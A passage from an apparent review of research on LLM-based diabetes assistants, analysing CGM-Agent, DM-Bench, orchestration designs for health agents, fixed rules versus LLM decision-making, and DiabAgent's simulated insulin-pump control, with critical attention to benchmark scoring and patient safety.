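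The marking adds some uncertainty. Gemini 3.0 Pro marked all the models, including itself. Cui and colleagues checked 40 of its judgements by hand, and its scores differed from theirs by an average of about 0.05 on precision and 0.04 on recall. Forty is a small sample, and an error of 0.05 is more than half the gap between the best and worst F1 among the four leading models. The team didn't report the same check for value accuracy. Llama-4 is clearly behind the leading group, but the scores are a weak basis for ranking the four leaders.

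No one scored the final replies for accuracy. Cui and colleagues measured only their readability, which was about tenth-grade level; the American Medical Association recommends sixth to eighth grade. One printed reply shows why accuracy matters at this stage too. A user asks how long after eating their glucose rises. Without meal records, the system looks for rapid rises and finds one that began at 9:37 am. The reply gives the size and speed of that rise, then states that glucose typically rises within 15 to 60 minutes of eating. That range isn't in the function's output, and the reply never mentions that the system has no record of when the user ate.

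### Asking what the user meant

Cui and colleagues also removed the input processor and sent each question straight to the analytical agent with the current date. With Gemini 3.0 Pro, F1 fell from 0.64 to 0.45 and value accuracy from 88% to 82%. The agent often left out inputs or requested metrics that didn't exist.

The team conclude that interpreting a question and computing the answer should be separate steps. The result fits that conclusion, but it could also be explained by the input processor's instructions, which list supported metrics and several standard ways of phrasing a request. Adding that material to the analytical agent's own prompt might have recovered some of the loss without a separate stage, but the experiment didn't test this.

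OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, which will probably choose functions better. But glucose readings can't show any model what a particular person means by "dawn", and the simplest remedy is to ask the user. In a small follow-up, the input processor could send the user one clarifying question. When one user requested the standard deviation of their glucose around dawn, the system initially used 4 am to 7 am on every day from 1 January to 29 February. Once the user had answered a clarifying question, it used 4 am to 6 am on 29 February alone.

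Across four people's records, one round of clarification raised average F1 from 0.60 to 0.66 and value accuracy from 85% to 89%. F1 fell for one person because the agent's lookups became too narrow. The clarifications came from a second program playing the user, which had access to the template behind each question, so its replies were more precise than many real users' would be.

### Questions that glucose readings can't answer

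The input processor also has to reject some questions. Interviewees asked, for example, which foods are generally safe and don't need "massive insulin boluses", and how Mounjaro, a diabetes and weight-loss drug, changes insulin needs. Neither question can be answered from glucose readings alone, and a wrong answer could affect how much insulin someone takes.

Gemini 3.0 Pro was the best at judging which questions it could answer, with an accuracy of 96%. That figure combines two kinds of mistake. Refusing a question the system could have answered annoys the user, but if it accepts one it can't answer, it may present real glucose figures as the answer to a question about food or insulin.

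Cui and colleagues don't report how many unanswerable questions each model wrongly accepted, but the number can be estimated from their published scores. Gemini 3.0 Pro accepted practically all 1,197 answerable questions, and its precision was 0.95, meaning that 95% of the questions it accepted were answerable. It therefore accepted about 1,197 ÷ 0.95 = 1,260 questions, of which about 63 were unanswerable. GPT-5.2 also accepted practically all the answerable questions, but its precision was 0.90, so it accepted about 1,330 questions, of which about 133 were unanswerable. Rounding in the published scores could change each count by about seven.

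Gemini 3.0 Pro accepted 12% of the 513 unanswerable questions, GPT-5.2 accepted 26% and Llama-4 accepted about a third. All five models tested at this stage refused at most 5% of the valid questions but accepted at least 12% of the unanswerable ones. A system that talks directly to patients should instead err towards refusing.

These percentages probably come from only nine original questions. One of them has 57 versions, so most of Gemini's 63 errors could come from misjudging that one question every time. Results on a wider range of questions could be much better or much worse.

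As a further safeguard, the analytical agent is instructed to return −1, a code for missing data, when a request needs insulin, food or sleep records. Some of the template questions needed such records, but the team didn't report separate scores for them. All the real questions they gave this stage were answerable, so they have no figures for how often it catches unanswerable questions that the input processor missed.

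The team also added the missing insulin and carbohydrate logs for the people with type 1 diabetes and wrote 132 new questions about these logs. Gemini 3.0 Flash reached an F1 of 0.987 and a value accuracy of 99.8%. Half of the questions were only about daily totals, so the result mainly shows that new data sources are easy to connect. The system still gives no advice on insulin doses because the team considered it too risky without professional oversight.

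### When the model does the sums itself

Many people will paste their readings into a general chatbot that may not run any code. *DM-Bench* (Cardei, Lamp and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how well this might work. The team, most of whom work for the sensor manufacturer Dexcom, gave LLMs the data itself, without a set of analysis functions like CGM-Agent's.

Their benchmark is far larger, with 360,600 questions based on a month of glucose readings and activity logs from 15,000 people, split evenly between type 1 diabetes, type 2 diabetes and a group with prediabetes or a general interest in health. The questions cover seven tasks, from calculating metrics to planning a week and deciding whether to call a doctor. Gemini 2.5 Pro marked each answer pass or fail on accuracy, faithfulness to the user's data, safety, clarity and usefulness, and human experts then reviewed the marking.

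GPT-5 had the highest accuracy across all tasks, at 92%. The models were least accurate at calculation, where they answered nine questions about each artificial one-day glucose trace. GPT-5 got 82% right, GPT-5 mini 79% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 60%. DeepSeek R1, the best of the open models, got 18%.

The nine questions varied greatly in difficulty. GPT-5 was 98% accurate when asked whether the user had stayed in range for a given share of the day, and 80% accurate when asked for a specific metric over a specific number of hours. It was 11% accurate on the mean amplitude of glycaemic excursions, a measure of the size of the day's large swings. Researchers calculate that measure in more than one way, so a few of the wrong answers may come from using a different formula.

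Three of the nine questions, such as a request to summarise the day's patterns, had no computed answer. The model that marked the responses had to judge those three from the data, and it had itself failed 40% of the calculation task. Counting only the six questions with a computed answer lowers GPT-5's average from 82% to about 76% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 60% to 48%.

GPT-5 mini was tested in both studies, which allows a rough comparison. When it read one day of data directly, it answered 80% of requests for a specific metric correctly. In CGM-Agent, where it had weeks of data and could call functions, its value accuracy on template questions was 94%. The questions and marking rules differ, but the higher score is consistent with the functions helping.

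An answer can pass the safety test while giving the wrong number, because the test checks for harmful suggestions, medical recommendations and diagnoses. On the calculation task, GPT-5's answers passed 99.8% of the time, although 18% of them were inaccurate. MedGemma, a small medical model, was 7% accurate and passed 82% of the time, so at least three quarters of its answers were wrong but still passed. The marker did sometimes fail an answer for false reassurance. In one case, Llama 3.1 told a user that they had spent no time above range in a 12-hour period, when the true figure was 59%.

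The other six tasks are closer to what patients worry about, but the data behind them is more limited. Cardei and colleagues had no records of insulin or other medication. For questions about a week or a month, they condensed each day into a morning, an afternoon and an evening. Fifteen minutes at 50 mg/dL during an afternoon otherwise spent at 130 would lower that afternoon's average by only about 3 mg/dL. If the model is given only averages, it can't warn about a low like that.

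### What the benchmarks leave out

Most questions in these tests have a number for an answer. Mirhosseini and Sefidgar (2026), in *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?*, reviewed eight benchmarks, including the three above, and classified 27,801 questions from the six whose questions were public. Data analysis made up 99.5% of them. Only 0.2% asked about the quality of the data, and these usually had no follow-up to test whether the system allowed for a gap in the data in its next answer. This is a serious omission for glucose records because sensors can lose a large share of their late-evening readings.

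Patients also want to know whether their numbers are good, which no function can calculate. *LLM-CGM* leaves out such questions because the answer depends on the person's medical circumstances. *What do LLMs value?* studies them by having five commercial LLMs compare pairs of glucose summaries from artificial type 1 diabetes profiles and pick the one that shows better control. Newer models agreed more closely than older ones with an index based on clinicians' judgements, though some disagreement remained over how much mild hypoglycaemia should count. In separate studies, clinicians have rated LLM explanations of glucose data directly.

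### What the model provider receives

Privacy limits this research as well as the products. Healey and Kohane used simulated type 1 records because the agreements covering many real datasets don't allow the data to be uploaded to an outside LLM. Cardei and colleagues used artificial traces for the calculation task because they couldn't legally release the real ones.

CGM-Agent's functions run on the user's device, so it does not upload the readings. Cui and colleagues assume that the provider runs the model faithfully but may store and exploit whatever it receives. They say their design keeps personal health data from ever leaving the device.

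That description goes too far, because the provider still receives the user's question, the dates and the results. The question may mention a drug, a workout or a menstrual cycle, as some of the interviewees' questions did. Results such as a month's average glucose or a count of low-glucose episodes are health information too.

Some results are quite detailed. The function that finds sharp rises returns the size and speed of each one, and its start and end to the minute. The charting function can return the average values behind a 24-hour curve, which for a single day could be very close to the actual readings. The protection therefore depends on how short a period the functions accept. A developer could strengthen it by setting a minimum period and removing exact times before the results leave the device.

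With commercial chatbots, privacy tends to depend on the company's promises about how it will handle the data. According to Diabettech's *ChatGPT Health*, a post on a diabetes technology blog, OpenAI keeps health conversations separate from other chats and states that it doesn't train its core models on them. Users have to trust the company to keep that promise, which they wouldn't need to do if it never received their readings.

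Running the LLM on the user's own device would also keep the question and the results private. But the open models that could make this possible were the least accurate in the tests of CGM-Agent. Llama-4's value accuracy on real questions was 44%, half that of Gemini 3.0 Pro.

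## Should a language model, fixed rules or both decide what happens next?

CGM-Agent runs the same three stages for almost every question, whereas the diet agent built on openCHA lets an LLM choose the tools and their order. This difference matters little when a system has two tools and one kind of question, but it matters more when the system can also coach people, search medical sources or interrupt someone whose glucose is falling, because one bad choice can mean that the right tool never runs. In Google's Personal Health Agent, an LLM decides what happens next. In the Personal Care Utility, fixed rules take over in an emergency. DiaSentinel's developers set the whole sequence in advance.

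### An LLM that assigns work to specialists

Heydari, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent*, describe a research system that answers questions about Fitbit data, blood tests and health in general. It isn't specific to diabetes and doesn't use glucose sensors, but some of the people in its tests had diabetes. An orchestrator directs three specialist agents, each an LLM with its own instructions and tools:

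- The data science agent plans a statistical analysis, writes the code and runs it.
- The domain expert agent interprets readings and medical records, with help from web search.
- The health coach agent asks about goals and obstacles and helps the user make a plan.

The orchestrator runs on Gemini 2.0, which Google has since replaced with much stronger models. It compares each message with six groups of requests that a team of experts drew up, each with its own assignment of agents. A request to explain a health topic goes to the domain expert alone. If someone asks why a reading changed, the domain expert is the main agent, which writes the reply, and the data science agent supports it with figures. For advice on a health condition, the coach leads and the other two support it. If several groups fit, the orchestrator must pick the one with the most supporting agents. It then adds the data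 science agent to any request that might concern the user's own data, "even just a bit".

The LLM therefore has less freedom than its role suggests. It mostly classifies requests, and people decided beforehand what should follow from each class.

Next, the orchestrator rewrites the question for each chosen agent. After the main agent drafts a reply, another LLM call reviews it. Heydari and colleagues describe this step as a check for coherence, completeness and accuracy. The prompt they print is narrower. It instructs the LLM to avoid asking users for information already in their data, but not to check whether the advice is correct or safe. After each turn, the orchestrator stores the user's goals, obstacles and preferences for later.

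In one printed conversation, a simulated user with type 2 diabetes wants to lose weight, walk 10,000 steps a day and stay out of hospital. The system finds that they average 5,463 steps a day and asks why these goals matter to them. When they mention snoring and pauses in their breathing, it says they might have sleep apnoea and urges them to see a doctor. A fixed script about weight and steps would probably have missed the possible sleep apnoea. But the system also recommends more walking and a different diet without asking which diabetes medicines the user takes. For someone on insulin or a sulfonylurea, those changes can cause low glucose.

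To evaluate the design, the team built 50 user profiles from the records of real Fitbit wearers and had another Gemini model play each person. Each simulated user talked to the Personal Health Agent and to two alternatives. One was a single agent that could write code and search the web. The other sent every question to all three specialists at once and merged their answers. Twenty lay readers and five coaching experts then ranked the conversations without knowing which system had produced them.

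| System | Lay readers ranked it best | Experts ranked it best | LLM calls per turn | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Health Agent | 48.7% | 80.0% | 6.5 | 205 seconds |
| All three specialists at once | 24.8% | 15.6% | 7.0 | 244 seconds |
| Single agent | 26.5% | 4.4% | 3.0 | 36 seconds |

The single agent was a rebuilt version of an earlier system with its own prompts, so its low ranking may have little to do with the lack of an orchestrator. The version that consulted all three specialists at once is a fairer comparison because it used the same specialists. The Personal Health Agent's large lead over it suggests that choosing which specialists answer and reviewing the draft improve a conversation.

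The rankings are weaker evidence about medical safety, because the five experts worked in fitness, nutrition and sports, and nobody followed the advice. The experts also read finished transcripts, so the rankings didn't account for the system's wait of more than three minutes per reply, over five times the single agent's. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) also found overhead on general tasks, where one type of multi-agent system needed 6.2 times as many turns as a single agent.

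Three minutes is a long time in an emergency, and the printed prompts include no separate route for emergencies. The system acts only when the user writes. Heydari and colleagues include "I just threw up blood" among their examples of what people ask, but symptoms don't appear in any of the six groups used to sort requests. A request that fits no group goes to Gemini without the specialists, which the prompt labels a safety fallback. Gemini may well tell the person to call an ambulance, but no code ensures this. The team acknowledge that a real system would have to detect high-risk questions and direct the people asking them to clinicians.

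If the data science agent's code crashes, the agent receives the error message and tries again until the code runs. But code that combines the wrong columns can return a wrong average without causing an error, so the agent doesn't retry it. Even with retries, the code scored only 79% in the team's tests.

Developers can log which agents ran and what each one returned, so they could trace much of a reply. Users may see far less of this information. For example, the printed diabetes conversation gives no source for any of its medical statements.

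### Rules for emergencies, a model for the wording

Most health agents wait for someone to ask a question. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (Vatsal, Dubey and Singh, 2026) reviewed 49 studies of LLM-led systems and found that about 92% had no way for an event to start them. Such systems can't warn a person who is asleep or hasn't noticed that their glucose is low.

Abbasian and colleagues' Personal Care Utility would run continuously. It uses fixed rules to turn sensor readings into named events, such as a rise in glucose after a meal. It also tracks the latest glucose reading, its direction, whether the person has eaten in the past two hours, whether they have moved in the past 30 minutes, and their situation, such as fasting or overnight. The orchestrator responds to each event with a safety alert, an answer to a question, a nudge (a short suggestion) or silence, which should be the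 most common outcome.

The team describe the design as a blueprint, not a finished system. They report no users, error rates or effects on glucose. Their two worked cases illustrate what the software should do, but nobody has yet shown that it works as intended.

In one case, the sensor shows glucose at 54 mg/dL and falling. A rule triggers an alert, and the system skips every step that depends on personal history or generated text. The person receives prewritten emergency instructions, even if they have turned notifications off. A request for a higher glucose target doesn't change the alert threshold.

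The paper doesn't specify the exact threshold or what should happen when glucose is at 65 mg/dL and falling fast. If the sensor reading is 10 minutes behind and blood glucose is falling steadily by 2 mg/dL per minute, blood glucose is about 20 mg/dL lower than the reading, so someone whose sensor shows 54 may be at about 34. A rule that also used the speed of the fall could warn them earlier, though it would cause more false alarms.

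In the other case, glucose has reached 212 mg/dL after lunch and is still rising. The system links the rise to a meal with 62 g of carbohydrate at 12:05 and to 30 minutes of sitting. In stored data, short walks have reduced this person's similar rises by about 30% on average. The orchestrator therefore authorises a nudge and schedules another check in 30 minutes. A separate component, an LLM in this design, writes the message only after that decision. The message suggests a 10- to 15-minute walk and adds that a short night's sleep may make the walk less effective.

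The separation should stop the message writer from altering the clinical content, but the sample message does alter it. According to the paper's breakdown, the system identified sitting as the most plausible cause that the person could still change. The message instead calls sitting the most likely reason for the rise, which is doubtful for someone who has just eaten 62 g of carbohydrate. A developer could prevent this by using a fixed sentence to state the cause and letting the LLM choose only the tone and the surrounding words.

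The rule for suggesting a walk also has a gap, because none of the five facts covers recent insulin doses. Exercise soon after a mealtime dose can push glucose too low, so the rule would need medication times, which the design collects elsewhere.

If a sensor stops sending data, the system carries on with the facts it still has and treats its conclusions as less certain. That works for a missing step count. But if the glucose sensor drops out, no reading can trigger the alert, and the person may hear nothing, just as they would when no alert is needed. Abbasian and colleagues describe no warning for a lost signal.

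Each recommendation should cite a guideline, an emergency protocol or a study in the system's knowledge base. The part based on the patient's own history is harder to trace because the stored history keeps changing. A doctor who asks in March why the system suggested a walk in January may find that the same inputs now produce different advice. The team propose saving a copy of the history with each decision.

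An earlier version of the design gave the orchestrator far more freedom. Abbasian and Jain (2025) wrote in *Personal Care Utility (PCU)* that it "doesn't follow fixed rules" and learns from how the user responds. In the 2026 paper, that learning cannot change how emergencies are handled, yet the paper refers readers to the 2025 paper for the full design. The two papers describe different orchestrators, and neither specifies how to choose between sending a nudge and staying silent.

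### A fixed sequence with a check at the end

Shueh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DIASENTINEL*, describe a system that runs inside a Taiwanese hospital and estimates which patients will develop type 2 diabetes within a year. Its reports go to clinicians, which makes it decision support, the second of Kishore and Navaneethan's four classes. The team call it a multi-agent system, but most of its agents are ordinary programs and none of them chooses the next step. The order is always the same:

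1. An LLM that the team trained on hospital records estimates each patient's risk. A formula then adjusts the estimates to match how often diabetes actually developed.
2. When a clinician opens a patient's page, a database query fetches the past year's records.
3. Six threshold rules pick out warning signs such as high fasting glucose, and another program labels the trend in each measurement.
4. A search program finds relevant passages in the American Diabetes Association's standards.
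5. An LLM writes the report and attaches a source, section and page to each recommendation it draws from those passages.
6. Four coded checks compare the report with the risk score, measurements, trends and citations. An LLM then judges whether the passages support the recommendations.

The last step only flags problems. The clinician sees the report, the flags and the original records on one page, and can accept or override each flag.

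The LLM adds little to the prediction itself. The usual measure is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops diabetes than to one who doesn't. The LLM scored 0.737 and XGBoost, a standard method for tabular data, scored 0.731, where guessing would score 0.5. XGBoost did better on a measure that gives more weight to finding rare cases, scoring 0.211 to the LLM's 0.146. Among the 1,619 patients in the LLM's high-risk group, 11.7% developed diabetes within a year, about twice the overall rate. The low-risk group contained roughly 48 of the 300 cases.

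The search step normally combines two ways of ranking passages, which together place 74.5% of the relevant ones in the top five. If the second ranking fails, the system uses the first alone, and the share falls to 70.4%. Even when both work, about a quarter of the relevant passages are missing from the top five, and readers can't discover them by checking the report's citations.

Shueh and colleagues tested the coded checks by planting 12 errors, such as a stable glucose trend reported as rising. The checks caught all 12 and raised no false alarms on 12 clean cases. With only 12 errors, though, a checker that misses one in five would still catch them all about 7% of the time. The team also designed the errors to match the checks, and an LLM's real mistakes may look different.

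The LLM check caught 16 of 20 unsupported recommendations. In three of the four misses, it returned "uncertain", which the software counted as a pass. Counting "uncertain" as a flag would have caught 19 of 20, but might also have caused more false alarms. In a system that communicates directly with patients, catching those three would easily justify more false alarms.

DiaSentinel has no urgent alert and little need for one, because it predicts risk over a year and a clinician starts each screening run. Its final step would need to change in a system for patients. A flag next to a wrong recommendation helps a doctor, who can check the records on the same page, but a patient may not know whether to believe the flag or the recommendation.

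### The case for letting the model choose

Patients rarely use the exact words that a programmer expected. *How Compliant is Sepsis Treatment?* (2026) describes how a rule that searches hospital records for the antibiotic piperacillin-tazobactam misses it when a doctor writes the brand name Zosyn. A diabetes rule that looks for the word "insulin" would also miss a patient who writes that they have taken their Humalog. An LLM will usually recognise both brand names. Supporters of fixed rules can reply that an LLM could read the text without also deciding what to do. In the sepsis system, the LLM only standardises the wording, and rules make the assessment. If the LLM misread a drug name, the rules would still be working from the wrong information.

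Nobody can write a rule for every question. *MedOrch* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a diagnostic system in which an LLM reasons through a case and calls a tool whenever it needs more evidence. Developers can add a tool by describing it in a list, without redesigning the system. The software records each call and its result, so people can trace the steps even though the LLM chooses them.

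However, a record of one run doesn't show what the system will do in the next. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) argues that letting an LLM choose its tools freely can make its sequence of steps unstable and leave it unclear who is accountable. It proposes a map of permitted steps, with set points where a person must review the result. MedOrch deliberately produces several lines of reasoning for the same case so that a doctor can compare them, but a patient at home who gets two different answers has no good way to choose between them.

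Conflicting goals are the hardest case for rules. Abbasian and Jain give the example of one agent that recommends a walk while another recommends rest. A rule can settle this only if someone anticipated the conflict, while an LLM can weigh the person's sleep, glucose and plans for the day. But a fixed order of priorities can put safety first and leave the LLM to choose among the safe options. Neither paper on the Personal Care Utility tests how well an LLM would make that choice.

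### The case for fixed rules

Rules are much easier to test than a language model. Four of the Personal Care Utility's five facts have 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 48 possible combinations. Dividing the fifth, the glucose reading, into five bands gives 240, and allowing any fact to be missing gives 1,080. A clinical team could read through every combination and correct the bad decisions before release, but could never do that for every message a patient might type.

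Rules can also be more accurate than an LLM. In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave a rule program and an LLM the same structured facts about people with lung cancer and had each choose a treatment scenario. The rule program matched the clinicians' plans in 79.9% of cases. The LLM's best result was 59.5%, with the guideline's rules in its prompt. It matched 58.3% with step-by-step reasoning, and 35.4% when worked examples were added.

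The study used models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and today's leading models would probably do much better. Even the small LLM equalled the rules, at 94.2%, when it reasoned step by step and was scored only on the broad group of scenarios. Speed may be a more lasting advantage of using rules. On another set of guideline questions, the study's combination of LLM and rules took 1.1 seconds per case, while a group of LLM agents took 152 seconds and was no more accurate.

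The same study contains the best argument against relying on rules alone. When Lu and colleagues replaced the structured facts with a free-text summary and an LLM's estimate of the cancer's stage, the rules' score fell from 67.0% to 24.7%, even though the rules themselves were unchanged. In diabetes, a correctly coded rule about exercise after insulin won't help if the system has misread when the person took the dose.

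A bad rule also fails in the same way every time. For example, the diet agent's conflicting limits would have triggered a warning for nearly every user. A consistent error is easier to find and needs only one correction, but somebody has to look for it.

Lu and colleagues also used stronger models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to help write the rule code, which the team then tested, reviewed by hand and froze. Testing and review can catch the models' mistakes before the software handles any cases. This approach suits decisions that a guideline already spells out, including much of the treatment of low glucose.

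No study has compared a language model, fixed rules and a combination of the two on the same diabetes task, so the choice depends on how quickly a mistake can do harm and whether anyone will catch it. There is a strong case for using fixed rules for alerts based on a sensor reading, because the input is a number, the right response is well known and there may be only minutes to act. An LLM can reasonably lead a conversation about meals or sleep.

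A person without a working sensor might type that they feel shaky and can't think straight. A glucose rule can't work without a reading, but an LLM can recognise the warning signs and send the same alert, with the same prewritten instructions, that the rule would have triggered. A sensible mixed design would let the LLM trigger that alert but never cancel one that a rule had triggered. If the LLM triggers it wrongly, the person gets an unnecessary alert, which is much less dangerous than a missed low.

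## Can a language-model agent control insulin safely?

An agent connected to an insulin pump gives treatment itself, whereas a low-glucose alert leaves treatment to the person who receives it. So far, researchers have tested such agents on simulated patients. In the largest test, an LLM agent scored slightly higher than a rule-based program that thousands of people with diabetes already use, but the comparison depends heavily on how often each could act and which glucose range counted as good.

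### How DiabAgent works

*DiabAgent* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave LLMs control of a simulated insulin pump for people with type 1 diabetes. A pump delivers a slow background supply of insulin, called basal insulin, all day and adds extra doses, called boluses, on command. The agent can give a bolus, raise or lower the basal rate for a set time, suspend the pump, or change the infusion set, the tubing that carries insulin under the skin. It can also request a finger-prick reading, have the patient eat fast-acting carbohydrate, or wait.

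The agent works in a loop:

1. It reads the recent glucose values, the insulin on board, the pump's log, any alarms or reports from the patient, and its own notes.
2. It estimates where glucose is heading.
3. It chooses one action and writes down the reason.
4. It sets a time to look again, and names events that should wake it sooner, such as an alarm or a reported meal.

A monitoring program then waits until the time is up or one of those events occurs. In the main test, Li and colleagues fixed the interval at one hour and allowed up to six extra decisions a day, so the agent had little control over its timing.

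The notes record how the patient has responded to meals, activity and insulin. In runs of several days, the conversation restarts each morning but the notes carry over. Because the LLM itself never changes, it can adapt to a patient only through these notes.

The simulated pump rejects any command that breaks its limits, such as a bolus that is too large or too soon after the last one. Li and colleagues describe no further safety layer in the main test.

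### 212 difficult weekends

The simulator, DiabetSim, calculates how glucose responds to food, insulin, exercise and illness in eight types of patient, whose sensitivity to insulin varies from day to day. It also simulates sensors that drift, lose data or misread when the wearer lies on them, and leaking infusion sets that can keep a recorded dose from reaching the body. The agent gets only the device readings, while the scoring program uses the true glucose.

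The benchmark built on it, SweetBench, has 32 scenario designs. Li and colleagues set up each one for four to eight simulated people, which gives 212 tasks of 72 hours each. The largest group, with 38 tasks, covers changes in insulin need, for instance after a bad night's sleep. Another 36 involve sensor errors, and 28 involve a pump that delivers less than it records. The rest involve slow or cancelled meals, overlapping doses, exercise and recovery from illness. Every task includes a complication, so the scores don't estimate how a controller would do in an ordinary week.

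In the main test, the controllers also received no reports of meals, exercise or illness. This is harder than normal pump use, since most wearers enter their carbohydrates, and it removes the information that an LLM should be best at using. Li and colleagues argue for an LLM because it can act on a message about a changed meal plan or a device problem, which a rule-based controller can use only if someone has already defined an input for it, but their main result doesn't test this.

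### One number for glucose control

The benchmark's score is a version of COGI, a composite index of sensor readings that *Evaluating Glucose Control With a Novel Composite Continuous Glucose Monitoring Index* (2019) introduced for adults with type 1 diabetes. It runs from 0 to 100:

COGI = 0.50 × time in range + 0.35 × low-glucose score + 0.15 × variability score

The low-glucose score is 100 × (1 − percentage of time below 70 mg/dL ÷ 15), and it is zero when that percentage exceeds 15. The variability score is 100 × (108 − standard deviation in mg/dL) ÷ 90, limited to between 0 and 100.

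Take someone who spends 65% of the time in range and 3% below 70, with a standard deviation of 40 mg/dL:

- time in range: 0.50 × 65 = 32.5
- low glucose: 0.35 × 80 = 28.0
- variability: 0.15 × 75.6 = 11.3

The total score is 71.8. Ten more percentage points of time in range would raise it by 5. Each extra percentage point of time below 70 mg/dL would lower it by about 2.33, so 2.1 extra points would cancel the gain. This person's time below 70 could then rise from 3% to 5.1%, or from 43 minutes a day to 74, and the score would stay the same, even though clinicians set a limit of 4% for most adults.

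The weights come from expert opinion, and the index has no separate term for time below 54 mg/dL, as *The Evolving Landscape of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Metrics in Type 1 Diabetes* points out. An hour at 45 mg/dL therefore counts the same as an hour at 68, apart from a small effect on variability, although it is far more dangerous.

Li and colleagues also narrowed the target range to 4 to 8 mmol/L (72 to 144 mg/dL), while the usual range extends to 180 mg/dL. A reading of 160 mg/dL is therefore within the international target range but outside SweetBench's, so SweetBench scores can't be compared directly with scores from real patients. In one group in the 2019 paper, automated insulin delivery raised COGI from 60.3 to 69.5, but those scores used the wider range.

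The narrow range may favour the agent, because its prompt included the scoring rule and an instruction to prefer 5 to 6 mmol/L when that was safe. A rule-based controller aims for the target in its settings, and Li and colleagues don't report the target they used. If it was higher, their controller lost points for aiming at it.

### The agent against OpenAPS

That controller was OpenAPS, open-source software that people with type 1 diabetes use to build their own automated insulin delivery systems. According to the OpenAPS design document, the program predicts glucose by subtracting the expected effect of insulin still active in the body from the current level. With glucose at 200 mg/dL, 2 units still active and a sensitivity of 45 mg/dL per unit, the prediction is 200 − 2 × 45 = 110 mg/dL. The program then compares that figure with the target, checks whether glucose is rising or falling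 faster than expected, and adjusts the basal rate. Newer versions also give very small boluses.

| Controller | Decides every | COGI | Time in 72–144 mg/dL | Low-glucose score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 min | 73.5 | 54.6% | 97.3 |
| OpenAPS | 15 min | 71.2 | 51.6% | 96.5 |
| Agent with GPT 6.1 Sol | 60 min | 70.6 | 49.1% | 97.9 |
| Agent with DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 60 min | 68.6 | 45.0% | 97.3 |
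| Agent with Kimi K3.1 Pro | 60 min | 67.2 | 43.6% | 96.7 |
| Agent with GLM 5.3 Flash | 60 min | 66.3 | 41.0% | 96.8 |
| Standard doses with extra rules | 15 min | 63.6 | 38.4% | 95.0 |
| Standard doses | 15 min | 61.2 | 33.8% | 94.5 |

Only one of the five models beat OpenAPS, by 2.35 points. About 1.5 of those points came from time in range, 0.6 from steadier glucose and 0.3 from fewer lows. The "standard doses" program is a poor guide to standard treatment, because it gives a meal bolus only when a meal is reported, and no meals were reported here.

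All five models did slightly better than OpenAPS on low glucose. If no run went past the 15% cut-off, the agent with Claude Opus 5.5 spent about 0.4% of the time below 70 mg/dL, or six minutes a day, compared with about eight minutes for OpenAPS. The weaker models scored lower because they left glucose too high. Over three days, that is less dangerous than letting it fall too low, and it is reassuring that none of the models improved time in range by allowing more lows. But an average over 212 episodes can hide a few bad ones.

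The decision intervals matter more than the gap between the top two. Li and colleagues also ran OpenAPS at other intervals. When it made a decision every hour, as the agent did, it scored 63.2, 10 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. It scored 68.4 with a decision every 30 minutes and 71.2 with one every 15 minutes. In everyday use OpenAPS recalculates every five minutes. Nobody ran it at that speed on the full benchmark, but it gained 2.8 points when the interval fell from 30 minutes to 15, and another gain of that size would put it ahead of Claude Opus 5.5.

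There are other reasons to distrust such a small lead. Li and colleagues approximated two parts of OpenAPS, including one that helps it detect unannounced meals, which were the main difficulty in the test. In the simulator, the agent could also treat low blood sugar with carbohydrate, but at home a person would have to be awake, notice the message and eat. The published averages are also reported without margins of error.

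The benchmark shows that a general-purpose LLM with no training in the simulator can come close to existing software at controlling glucose while acting a quarter as often, but it doesn't show that an LLM does better.

### What improved the agent's control

The agent scored much higher when it had more information. Li and colleagues tested it in two scenarios, one with a leaking infusion set and one with mixed exercise, and varied what it was told. When it made hourly decisions from device data alone, it scored 55.2 on the leak and 82.1 on the exercise. Adding the time and carbohydrate content of each meal raised the scores to 60.1 and 96.3, and adding free-text reports raised them to 98.4 and 97.9.

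Nearly all of the gain on the exercise task came from meal entries, which ordinary pumps already accept, whereas nearly all of the gain on the leak task came from the text. The leak result is the paper's best evidence for using a language model, though it comes from single runs with one simulated man. Li and colleagues also report no run in which a rule-based program got the same facts through a menu. If a button labelled "my infusion set is leaking" would have worked as well, the language model adds only convenience.

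Deciding more often helped less. With device data alone, deciding every 15 minutes instead of every two hours added 10.5 points on the leak and 3.7 on the exercise. It also used about four times as much LLM input as deciding hourly.

The personal record seems to help too. Over seven days with six simulated patients, the agent averaged 71.1 when it lost its notes each night, 74.4 when it kept them, and 78.7 when it also reviewed each day and planned the next. By the last day, the version with daily reviews was almost 12 points ahead of the version without notes, and no patient spent any time below 70 mg/dL. Each figure comes from one run per patient, and the version without notes varied from 66.9 to 76.3 between days. The 3-point gain from notes alone could therefore easily be luck, though the gain from the daily review looks more solid.

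The most promising design combined the agent with a conventional controller, which adjusted the basal rate whenever a new sensor reading arrived while the agent made its slower decisions. Li and colleagues tried it on three cases:

| Controller | Woman, 39, slow meals | Boy, 15, stress | Boy, 9, after illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background controller alone | 71.8 | 79.1 | 67.7 |
| Agent alone, with a pump | 80.6 | 80.2 | 74.7 |
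| Both | 85.2 | 82.8 | 74.5 |

The combination did clearly better in one case, slightly better in another and no better in the third. In principle, the background controller can also keep adjusting insulin if the LLM is slow or offline. However, Li and colleagues gave the agent's basal settings priority until they expire or the agent cancels them, so a mistaken setting overrides the controller, which reacts faster. I would expect a safer default to let the controller always cut insulin when glucose is low, whatever the agent had requested.

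### Two good catches and a missed leak

Three episodes from the main test show how the agent acted in individual cases. In one, a nine-year-old girl missed breakfast after her mealtime bolus and then exercised, while her sensor read too high. On the first morning, the sensor showed about 94 mg/dL. The agent requested a finger-prick check, got 50, and gave 12 g of carbohydrate. On the second morning, it recalled the error, checked again and got 51 when the sensor showed 91. On the third, it cut her basal insulin before her glucose began to fall. She still spent 3.5% of the time below 70 mg/dL, compared with 11% under OpenAPS.

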